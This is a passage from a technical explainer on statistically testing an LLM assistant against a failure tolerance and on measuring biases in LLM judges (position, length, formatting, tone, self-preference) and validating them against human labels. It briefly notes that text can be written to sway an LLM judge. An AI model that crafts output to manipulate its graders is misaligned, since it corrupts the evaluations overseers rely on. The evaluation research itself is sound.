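Bhardwaj's verdict applies to a single scenario, meaning one input run many times. The shop's tolerance covers everything customers ask, so repeated runs of one prompt provide less evidence about whether the shop meets it than they seem to.

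Suppose the testers had written 40 prompts, run each one 10 times, and again found 12 failures in 400 outputs. Seven came from a prompt about an order that arrived in two parcels, four from one about a gift, and one from a third. The other 37 prompts produced no failures. The testers now know a lot about two-parcel orders, but their claim about all customers still rests on only 40 kinds of question. The true failure rate may be far below or far above 3%, depending on how common two-parcel orders are among real questions.

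The within-prompt correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. If every prompt is equally likely to fail, $\rho$ is 0 and a repeat run is as informative as a new prompt. If each prompt either always fails or never does, $\rho$ is 1 and nine of the ten runs on each prompt add no information. The counts above give a $\rho$ of about 0.5.

Let $J$ be the number of prompts and $m$ the runs of each. The variance of the observed rate has a part from differences between prompts, $\sigma_b^2$, and a part from differences between runs, $\sigma_w^2$:

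$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Jm}$$

Since $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$, this is the same as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}{Jm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The fraction in front is what the variance would be if the $Jm$ outputs were independent, and the term in brackets is the design effect. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5, so the 400 outputs are as informative as about 73 independent ones. With 73 outputs, a 3% failure rate has an upper bound of nearly 9%, so the result changes from a pass to "not enough evidence".

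A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question of GAIA and FRAMES, two benchmarks that require looking up information and reasoning about it, and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. On the 53 easiest GAIA questions, an agent based on GPT-4o was right in 22.7% of 3,392 runs. Treating all runs as independent, as one formula in the paper does, would give a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. The paper's results give a margin of 8.7 points, about six times as wide, as expected from the design effect.

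For a fixed number of outputs, the tester should use as many different prompts as possible. In the first formula, the first term shrinks with every added prompt, while the second depends only on the total, $Jm$. Mustahsan and colleagues compare 100 questions run 4 times each with 10 questions run 40 times each. Both use 400 runs, but the first has a standard error 68% lower. They assume a stronger correlation than any they measured, but at a correlation of 0.5 the reduction is still about 65%. Repeats are worthwhile when no more prompts are available, or when the tester wants to know how consistent the assistant is.

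The same paper also proposes that an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if the within-question correlation rises too. This is hard to accept, because a less consistent agent can still be right more often. In the paper's own results on FRAMES with web search, GPT-5 had a lower correlation than GPT-4o (0.50 against 0.74) but higher accuracy (77% against 64%).

Different prompts can also be related, as when a tester writes twenty rewordings of one question about gifts or ten questions about one policy paragraph. Anthropic, which published Miller's paper, recommends computing the standard error over the units the tester drew at random, such as passages of text that each have several questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites Miller as finding that the corrected standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. If they are three times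 as large, the sample carries a ninth of the information it seems to have.

### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

Whether differences between prompts count as uncertainty depends on the claim. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, a statistical framework for AI evaluations. *New Report*, the NIST web page introducing it, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions).

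The observed 3% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points as an estimate for the shop's 40 prompts alone, and about 2 points as an estimate for all questions like them. Treating the 400 outputs as independent gives 0.85 points, which is too large for the first and too small for the second. The second estimate is almost always the relevant one for a tolerance, since customers will ask questions the testers didn't. Its standard error is valid only if the 40 prompts resemble a random sample of what customers ask, which no formula can ensure.

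An evaluator can estimate generalized accuracy by averaging the results for each question and then calculating the uncertainty from the spread of those averages. NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which give each question its own difficulty and assume that the difficulties follow a common distribution. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a model of this type to account for repeated runs of the same prompt. Using data from 22 LLMs on three benchmarks, NIST shows that the mixed models give narrower intervals than simple averages. However, they require more assumptions, which is a serious drawback when failures are rare. If 37 of 40 prompts never fail, the data contain very little information about how difficulty is distributed, so the estimate depends largely on the assumed distribution.

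The statistical models can also show how much information repeated runs add on a particular task. NIST compares "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, with "Formal Fallacies", where an LLM decides whether an argument is valid. The tested LLMs averaged about 83% on both. On the table problems, their results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. Ten runs of a table question therefore add less information than ten runs of a fallacy question.

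Official guidance on running evaluations offers less help with this decision. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft of a separate document, AI 800-2. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the last stage in that draft covers analysing and reporting results. An international network of government AI institutes then built on NIST's work in NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which advises evaluators to choose the number of test items and trials by balancing statistical power against cost, but leaves the interpretation of results out of scope.

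### Comparing two versions

Engineers often want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. They should run both on the same prompts, because the hard prompts are then equally hard for both. Suppose the old version fails on 20 of 400 prompts and the new one on 12, with 10 prompts that defeat both. The old version alone fails on 10 prompts, and the new version alone fails on 2. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the versions differ:

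$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_{01}-n_{10}|-1)^2}{n_{01}+n_{10}} = \frac{(|10-2|-1)^2}{12} \approx 4.1$$

If the versions were equally good, a value this large would occur about 4% of the time. A test that ignores the pairing and compares 5% with 3% gives about 15%, which most people would not count as a difference. Pairing helps here because both versions failed many of the same prompts. If they had shared only 2 failures, the counts would be 18 and 10, and McNemar's test would find no clear difference either.

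McNemar's test treats each outcome as fixed, although a second run might change it. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a study of agents that fix software bugs, notes this limit and repeats some of its runs to see how much the results vary. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs per prompt reduces only prediction noise.

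The testers must also keep everything else the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark, differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. A team that changed its prompt and moved to bigger machines between two tests could wrongly credit the machines' gain to the prompt.

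With thousands of prompts, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. So under Bhardwaj's regression test, a new version counts as worse only if the drop is both significant and at least as large as a minimum the tester chose beforehand. Before a release, the shop still has to compare the new version's own upper bound with the tolerance.

### Testing until something passes

Programmers who meet a flaky test often run it again, and if it passes they move on. With a tolerance test, this habit defeats the purpose. An assistant with a true rate just above 5% has a 3.6% chance of passing one test of 400 outputs. Over ten tests with fresh questions, the chance that it passes at least once is

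$$1-(1-0.036)^{10} \approx 0.30$$

Over twenty tests it is about 51%. The bound from the last, successful test will still look like a 95% bound. The same arithmetic applies if the engineers change the prompt before each attempt but none of the changes helps.

*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports two scores that show how much better retries can make a system look. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in $k$ runs, and Pass^k is the share it completes every time. An agent that succeeds on 70% of runs of every task has a Pass@3 of 97% and a Pass^3 of 34%. A customer gets one run, so the figure to compare with a tolerance is the 70% single-run success rate.

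The shop can test an assistant more than once if it plans the tests in advance. The simplest way is to divide the 5% error among them. With five planned tests, each gets 1%, and an assistant can have at most 10 failures in 400 outputs to pass, instead of 12. If the assistant hasn't changed, the shop may also add new results to the earlier ones. Suppose it plans two tests at 2.5% each and finds 15 failures in the first 400 outputs, which is not enough evidence to pass the assistant. Another 400 outputs bring the total to 27 failures in 800. The 97.5% upper bound calculated from all 800 is about 4.9%, so the assistant passes.

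Bhardwaj adapts Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which usually needs fewer outputs than a test of fixed size because it checks the evidence after each one. The shop might choose a 5% chance of passing an assistant whose true failure rate is 5%, and a 10% chance of rejecting one whose true rate is 3%. The test keeps a score that starts at zero. Each acceptable output adds $\ln(0.97/0.95) \approx 0.021$, and each failure subtracts $\ln(0.05/0.03) \approx 0.51$, so one failure cancels about 25 acceptable outputs. The assistant passes if the score reaches $\ln(0.90/0.05) \approx 2.9$ and is rejected if it falls to $\ln(0.10/0.95) \approx -2.3$. If the true rate is 3%, the test needs about 500 outputs on average, compared with about 900 for the test of fixed size. Bhardwaj reports a 78% reduction in sample size in experiments with agents, but the reduction is smaller when the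 true rate is close to the limit.

If an assistant must pass every criterion, adding criteria raises the chance of holding back a good one. An assistant with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. The chance of releasing a bad assistant doesn't grow, because it would still have to pass the test for the criterion it breaks. False "fail" verdicts also accumulate, and Bhardwaj limits them with the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each verdict as the number of tests grows. Rankings can need a similar correction. When *evalci* reanalysed a public comparison of many models with a correction for multiple tests, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

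None of these corrections helps if the engineers have seen the questions. Once they have adjusted the prompt until the 12 failed answers come out right, a second run on the same 400 questions may show no failures, but the bound computed from it is meaningless because the assistant has been fitted to that sample. Liang therefore recommends rotating sets of held-out questions. Liang also wants every failure found in use to become a permanent test case. This helps the shop notice when an old fault returns, but the shop has to keep those cases out of the random sample it uses to estimate the failure rate.

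## Controlled experiments on what changes an LLM judge's verdict

LLM judges make mistakes, which the calculations so far have ignored, and some of these mistakes follow a pattern. A judge may fail a correct answer because it is long-winded, or pass a wrong one because it is neatly formatted. Researchers look for these patterns by changing one feature that doesn't affect an output's quality and counting how many verdicts change.

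The refund shop could take 100 of its assistant's answers and add a polite sentence unrelated to refunds to each. The deadlines stay the same, so the verdicts should too. If 12 verdicts change, some of those changes may be due to chance, because a judge can give different verdicts on identical text. The shop therefore also has to send the original answers to the judge twice to measure how often that happens.

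Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran this design on seven LLM judges with CALM, an existing collection of bias tests. The judge reads two answers to the same question, one better than the other, and picks one. Each judge received every original prompt twice and every altered prompt once, 15,195 requests in all. Let $CR$ be the share of verdicts that stay the same on a plain repeat, and $RR$ the share that stay the same after the alteration. The effect of the altered feature, which the paper calls the excess, is

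$$E = CR - RR$$

When Claude Haiku 5.5 judged the same pairs of answers to user questions again, about 91% of its verdicts stayed the same, so about 9% changed without any alteration. If 12% changed after an alteration, only about 3 percentage points would be beyond that baseline. A study that didn't repeat the unaltered judgments would attribute all 12 points to the alteration.

Most of these experiments use pairwise grading, whereas a test against a tolerance uses single-output grading. An order effect can't arise when the judge sees only one answer. Length, formatting, tone and authorship can still affect the verdict, but the effects may differ in size from those in pairwise experiments. These factors can easily change a choice between two similar answers but are probably less likely to change the verdict on an answer that gives a plainly wrong deadline.

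### Answer order

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that LLM judges favoured answers because of their position, their length, or because the judge had written them. The effect of position has shrunk the most since then. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests of two older judges, swapping the two answers changed 37 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for GPT-4o. It changed at most 6 in 100 for each of the five judges from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B).

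Other studies find large order effects in some fairly recent models, especially small ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed 21 judges each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge unaffected by order would choose the first answer half the time. The rate at which judges chose the first answer differed from half by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) called the effect negligible in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it used pairs of identical answers, which is an easy test to pass because the judge can call a tie.

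The same model can also favour different positions on different tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first-shown answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the order affected GPT-4o-mini's choice in 329 comparisons, and in 273 of those it picked the second-shown summary both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908 such comparisons and picked the first-shown summary both times in only one. A team that has measured the order effect on one task shouldn't assume it will be the same on another.

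The order in which a judge sees two answers matters most when they are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 13 judges six answers to each of 650 questions and had them compare every pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of pairs when six models of very different ability had written the answers, and on 25% when one model had written all six. For GPT-5-Chat, the figures were 14% and 44%. These percentages include some random variation, because the study didn't separate it from the effect of order.

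The usual remedy for position bias is to grade each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, which doubles the number of judgments. Soumik tried this on 400 MT-Bench pairs with recorded human preferences. Agreement with those preferences rose for all five judges, but only by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing, agreement fell for all five by 1.5 to 11.1 points because the rule turned some correct verdicts into ties.

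Swapping also leaves errors that don't depend on order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with the reference verdicts in the JudgeBench benchmark. Where the two orders gave conflicting winners, the judges' verdicts in the original order were right 47–51% of the time, which is about chance. Where both orders gave the same winner, the verdicts were right 60–69% of the time, so swapping identified the least reliable verdicts but still missed many errors.

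### Length, formatting and tone

Soumik also built pairs of answers to test length and formatting. In 50 pairs, one answer was the other padded to about 2.8 times its length with no new facts. In the formatting pairs, the answers had the same content, but one used markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and the other was plain prose. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the padded or formatted answer, minus the share in which it picked the other. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie and score 0.

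| Judge | Padded answer | Markdown answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Favouring markdown would be reasonable if it is easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while every LLM judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73–97% of the time on the same pairs. Although the sample is small, the gap is wide.

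The results for length are more mixed. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 reflects a net difference of only six pairs, so it is weak evidence of a preference for shorter answers. When Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, all five judges picked the complete version at least 88% of the time, so they could distinguish substance from padding when the difference was large.

The newest judges seem to have moved further against padding. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but all five 2026 judges were biased against them, even when the padded answer was better. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes the standard correction for length bias, a "length-controlled win rate", which researchers devised after finding that GPT-4 as a judge favoured longer answers of comparable quality. They fit a regression that predicts the verdict partly from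 the difference in length, then remove the effect of length from the prediction. This method still works if the length effect is estimated separately for each judge, but a fixed penalty on long answers, designed for an older judge, would make a 2026 judge's bias worse.

Emotional tone is now a bigger problem than order. CALM includes answers that GPT-4-Turbo rewrote to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. On questions with a definite answer, the 2026 judges picked the better answer 94–98% of the time before any alteration, but only 77–84% of the time across the tests that added padding or emotion. Some of the drop may be sound judgement, because the better answer in these pairs was the clearer one, and a fearful rewrite may be less clear. The 2026 judges also picked the better answer less often when it carried one of CALM's invented citations, but marking an answer down for a made-up reference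 isn't necessarily a mistake.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, so most of the bias remained. None of Soumik's remedies reduced the length effect in every judge. For formatting, Soumik recommends the simpler remedy of giving every answer the same format before the judge sees it, but did not measure the result. The refund shop can do this with a few lines of code, unless its rubric has a criterion about formatting.

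### The judge's own text and its relatives'

A judge that gives its own answers high scores may be biased, or its answers may be good. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model. Without that comparison, researchers can mistake ordinary errors on hard questions for self-preference.

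In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges scored their own selections and those of other models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its scores for itself and for others, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After controlling for quality, the study found no significant self-preference on average, though the judges differed considerably from one another.

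*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about medical answers. It compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the rank the same answer gets from outside judges. All eight judges ranked their own answer higher than the outside judges did, and seven still did so without the rubric. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes a similar comparison, with three other models as the neutral judges, and finds that writing style and post-training data influence this self-preference.

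The studies used different tasks, and a selection may contain less of a model's own phrasing than a full answer does. That would fit a possible cause of self-preference described in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which is that judges may favour low-perplexity text, meaning text whose words the judge's own network rates as likely. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity. On present evidence, self-preference occurs in some settings, but a tester can't assume it in every judge.

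Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to reduce a judge's preference for its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing the names reduced this preference by only about 8%. Using another model from the same family as the judge doesn't help either, because judges favoured their family's answers about as much as their own. If the refund assistant runs on one company's model, the shop should use a judge from another company. This may not remove the whole effect, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave similarly to them.

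### The same output graded many times

Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, had five judges score real answers from a company's chatbot ten times each, at temperature 0 and at temperature 1. The judges gave scores between 0 and 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness. Completeness scores varied the most. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 almost eliminated the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and reduced it for the two GPT models, but made little difference for the two Claude models. At temperature 1, Gemini scored consistently on most questions, but on a few it gave the same answer 0 for accuracy in some runs and 1 in others.

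Some disagreement between judges came from ambiguous criteria. One answer explained why the chatbot couldn't supply a diagram. Gemini scored the answer 1 for completeness because the explanation was full, while GPT-4o scored it 0.5 because it suggested no alternative. Specifying in the rubric whether a refusal must offer an alternative would settle this. Lau also found that judges sometimes broke the required reply format, so software recorded the wrong scores.

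Verdicts on yes/no questions look far more stable. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) ran four judges at temperature 0 on 320 generated texts, 90 times each, for a total of 115,200 judgements. The texts were performance reviews and career statements, and the questions included whether the word count was at most 200 and whether the tone was constructive. On average, the judges repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time.

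The judges' stated reasons were much less stable than their verdicts. On the word-count question for the performance reviews, a judge's most common count appeared in only about 19% of runs. A judge might report 185 words once and 192 the next time, and answer "yes" both times. The "yes" could still be correct, because a text of 150 words is under the limit even if the judge miscounts by ten. But Shergadwala didn't check whether the verdicts were right, and a judge that always answered "yes" would have been perfectly stable. Shergadwala recommends counting words with code.

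Pairwise verdicts fall somewhere in between. In Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 study, judges repeated 91–98% of their verdicts on user questions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that individual verdicts flipped at temperature 0 with the model version fixed, though the same candidate won overall in all ten reruns. One candidate was clearly stronger, so the flips were unlikely to change the winner.

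A failure rate is more sensitive to flipped verdicts. Suppose 3% of the refund assistant's answers are wrong and every verdict has a 2% chance of flipping at random. The judge will flag about 4.9% of answers, just under the 5% tolerance, because there are far more acceptable answers to flip than wrong ones.

### Why a judge can be consistent and wrong

Running a judge repeatedly on the same answer measures only the error that changes between runs. A judge that hasn't been given the refund policy may pass the 60-day answer every time.

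Setting an LLM judge's temperature to 0 can hide how much its verdicts would otherwise vary. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) ran small open judges 100 times on each prompt and calculated a reliability score, where 1 means that the repeats all reflect one underlying judgement. At temperature 0 the outputs were identical and the score was 1, but at temperature 1 the same judges scored between 0.46 and 0.72. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call the result at temperature 0 "fixed randomness", because it repeats a single draw without showing how uncertain that draw was.

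Taking a majority vote over several runs has a similar limit. If a judge has a chance $q$ of grading a particular answer correctly, the chance that a majority of three independent runs is correct is

$$3q^2 - 2q^3$$

This is 97% for $q = 0.9$ but only 22% for $q = 0.3$, where voting makes the judge more consistent and more often wrong.

A reference answer addresses errors of this kind directly by supplying the fact the judge lacks. If the prompt states that the deadline is 14 June, the judge no longer has to recall the policy or calculate the date. However, a reference answer doesn't correct a bias toward markdown, and any mistake in it carries into every verdict. Soumik also tested reference answers but left them out of the main comparison, so reports no headline figure for the gain.

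Another common remedy is to split the rubric into separate questions. Feng and colleagues attribute many conflicting verdicts to a judge's criteria shifting from one pair to the next. They had the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question, which reduced conflicts between the two answer orders by 16.1%. In Soumik's tests, a rubric with five scored criteria changed agreement on MT-Bench by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by 8 points. Adding step-by-step reasoning and both answer orders raised agreement on MT-Bench more, from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best result in the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed.

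Lukassen and colleagues tested splitting a rubric more directly, by asking eight typed decision models one question per criterion and averaging the results. These models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and they cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges. The order effect also returns with them, with an excess of up to 24 in 100. After splitting, the average bias rose in six models, stayed the same in one, and fell from 11.8 to 7.7 in the other. The models judged which answer was better on each criterion, so the result may not apply to pass/fail items. Still, it gives no reason to expect splitting a rubric to remove bias. The clearer benefit of splitting is that people can see which criterion an answer failed.

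### The UK AI Security Institute's regression framework

Controlled pairs test one feature at a time, but in a team's ordinary grading records many features vary at once. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute propose separating their effects with a generalised linear model, which predicts a grade from a weighted sum of features such as who graded the answer, which model wrote it and how long it is. A bias appears as a weight, or coefficient, that differs from zero.

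One of the paper's worked analyses concerns length. A fictional researcher called Florence and an LLM judge compare answers from three models, A, B and C. Let $p$ be the chance that a grader picks the first-listed answer, and $d$ the number of tokens by which that answer is longer. In simplified notation, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{pair}} + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \gamma_{\text{grader}}\,d$$

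$\beta_0$ measures the general tendency to pick the first-listed answer, and $\beta_{\text{grader}}$ measures an individual grader's own tendency to do so. $\beta_{\text{pair}}$ accounts for the difference between the two models. $\gamma_{\text{grader}}$ is the length effect, which is zero if length makes no difference. If it were 0.01, an extra 100 tokens would raise the chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to 73%.

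Florence and the judge each have their own $\gamma$. The regression treats the two values as draws from a common distribution, which helps when one grader has graded few answers. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient. In the example, the judge's length coefficient is clearly positive. The three models still rank A, B, C after the regression adjusts for length, so Florence can keep her conclusion that A is best.

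The evidence of bias is the amount by which the judge's coefficient exceeds Florence's. A positive coefficient alone doesn't prove bias, because longer answers may be better, and a good grader would then also pick them more often. To test for self-preference, the model adds a term for each combination of grader and author. In the paper's example, the ranges for the judge's own model and the other model partly overlap, so Florence would need more data.

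The framework can also show why graders disagree, which an agreement score alone can't. In another example, Krippendorff's α, an agreement score where 0 means chance-level agreement, is negative. When Florence removes each grader's general strictness from the predicted scores, α rises substantially. The graders had disagreed mostly about how generous to be and much less about which answers were better.

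These examples all use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but not how biased real judges are. The UK AI Security Institute's shorter account, *LLM judges on trial*, explains that the same approach works for pass/fail verdicts, scales and counts. The refund shop could have staff and the judge grade the same answers, then model how the chance of a "fail" verdict depends on the answer's length, its formatting and the grader.

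### Several judges

How much a panel of judges helps depends on how much their errors overlap. If three judges each make mistakes on 20% of answers independently, the majority verdict is wrong on about 10%. If they all make the same mistakes, it is still wrong on 20%.

Feng and colleagues measured fairly small gains from using a panel of judges. A panel of three strong judges gave conflicting verdicts on 24.5% of the hard pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member alone. A panel of three weaker judges reduced conflicts from 13.3% to 11.6% on the easy pairs, but only from 41.5% to 40.0% on the hard pairs. Letting copies of one model debate before the verdict usually increased conflicts. With Qwen3-4B, conflicts on the easy pairs rose from 12.9% to 33.4%, although a larger Qwen model improved on the hard pairs.

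Small gains would be expected if judges share many of their errors, and Lukassen and colleagues found direct signs that they do. The prompts that changed the verdicts of the 2026 LLM judges were largely the same ones that affected the typed decision models (correlation 0.95). Some emotional rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives another example. LLM judges' ratings of verbosity followed response length much more closely (correlation 0.87) than people's ratings did (0.44), and adding more judges of the same kind would not have closed that gap.

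Shergadwala notes that people can also write text to sway a judge. A panel protects against this only if most of its members are unaffected. Panels are most useful against faults peculiar to one model, such as a preference for its own writing. Three judges from three companies would reduce that risk for the refund shop, but if all three favour neat formatting, a well-formatted 60-day answer could still pass unanimously.

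## Studies that compare LLM judges with human raters

Anyone who knows the refund policy would recognize that the 60-day answer is wrong. To find out how many such failures its judge misses, the shop has to collect people's verdicts on the same outputs and compare them with the judge's. The people's verdicts are the human reference labels, and the outputs with both kinds of verdict form the validation set.

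### Building a validation set

The shop first draws answers at random from the conversations the judge will grade. If the assistant hasn't launched yet, it can use conversations from a trial with real customers. Questions the engineers make up are a poor substitute because they are usually clearer than what customers write, so the judge may look better than it is.

At least two people who know the policy then label every answer separately, using the same rubric as the judge and without seeing its verdicts. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the protocol for a study of community health workers in Rwanda, describes this step for a harder subject. Under the protocol, 12 licensed general practitioners in four panels of three practise together on ten simulated cases to agree on how to read the rubric. Each panel member then reviews the transcripts alone.

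Next, the shop measures how often its labellers disagree, because this limits how closely any judge can match them. If two staff members agree on 90% of answers, no judge can agree with them more than 95% of the time on average, since it can match only one of them on each disputed answer. The labellers discuss the disputed answers and settle on a final label, but the shop also keeps the original labels. Some disputes will come from the rubric. If staff can't agree whether "you should have your money in about a week" breaks a criterion, the shop has to rewrite the criterion and have those answers relabelled.

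The engineers may use only part of the labelled answers to improve the judge. Suppose the shop has 1,505 and sets 500 aside for this. The engineers read the judge's mistakes on the 500, add missing policy text to its prompt and try other wordings. Then they run the judge once on the other 1,005 and report only that result. Answers from the same conversation must all go into the same part, or the engineers will tune the judge on near-copies of the answers they test it on. If they dislike the result and change the prompt, they need new labelled answers for the next report.

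### What percentage agreement hides

Suppose the results on the 1,005 answers look like this (the figures are again invented):

| | Judge: fail | Judge: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff: fail | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Staff: pass | 39 | 936 | 975 |
| Total | 66 | 939 | 1,005 |

The judge and the staff agree on 963 of 1,005 answers, or 95.8%. A judge that passed every answer would agree with the staff more often, on 975 answers, or 97.0%. Failures are so rare that missing all of them lowers agreement by only 3 percentage points.

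Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if the judge handed out the same number of fails at random:

$$p_e = \frac{30}{1005}\cdot\frac{66}{1005} + \frac{975}{1005}\cdot\frac{939}{1005} \approx 0.908$$

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.958-0.908}{1-0.908} \approx 0.54$$

For the judge that never flags anything, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.970, so κ is 0. Kappa therefore ranks the two judges correctly. It still combines missed failures and false alarms in one number, though, and the shop cares about them differently. Three other figures from the table keep them apart:

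$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{27}{30} = 90\%$$

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{39}{975} = 4\%$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{27}{66} \approx 41\%$$

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are failures. Here most flags are false, even though the false-alarm rate is low, because there are 32 times as many acceptable answers as failures. The judge also flags 6.6% of all answers when only 3.0% are failures. The shop can correct this overestimate using the detection and false-alarm rates.

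A second judge might miss 18 failures and raise 24 false alarms. It makes 42 mistakes, the same number as the first judge, so its agreement is also 95.8%, but it detects only 40% of failures. Readers can't distinguish the two judges if a report gives only the agreement.

The detection rate is based on only 30 failed answers, of which the judge flagged 27. The exact one-sided 95% lower bound is about 76%, so the judge may be missing nearly a quarter of all failures. A random sample of 100 answers would contain about three failures, too few for a useful estimate of the detection rate.

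The shop can add failures from elsewhere, such as customer complaints, but this changes what some of the measures mean. On a set of 100 failures and 100 acceptable answers, a judge with the same detection and false-alarm rates would have a κ of 0.86 and a precision of 96%. The judge is no better, so a κ from such a set can't be compared with one from ordinary traffic. The extra failures must also come from a source that doesn't depend on the judge. If staff find them by reading the answers the judge flagged, every one will be a failure the judge has already detected.

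### The Alternative Annotator Test

None of these figures comes with a pass mark. A κ of 0.54 could be poor on a task where people nearly always agree and very good on one where they rarely do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose to settle the matter by comparing the judge with individual people. They want to know whether the judge matches the rest of the group about as well as a member of the group does. The test needs at least three people and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items:

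1. Leave out one person. On each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out.
2. Count how often the judge's share was at least as high as the person's ($\rho^f$), and how often the person's was at least as high as the judge's ($\rho^h$). Ties count towards both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance ε gives the judge some credit for being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
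4. Repeat this for every person, and correct the results for the number of tests (with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which allows for tests that depend on one another).
5. Calculate the winning rate ω, the share of people for whom the judge passed step 3. If ω is at least 0.5, the judge may replace a human annotator.

Suppose three of the shop's experts label 100 answers, and the tester leaves out one of them, Ana. Ana and the judge match the other two experts equally well on 90 answers, the judge matches them better on 4, and Ana matches them better on 6. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.94 and $\rho^h$ is 0.96. The judge did slightly worse than Ana, but with an ε of 0.2 it clearly "wins" against her, because winning only requires that the judge not be much worse.

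Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024 or so, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the models couldn't process images, so they sat out two datasets. These are the results when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Dataset and task | Human annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| WAX: relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
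| LGBTeen: emotional support in LLM answers | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench: comparing two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
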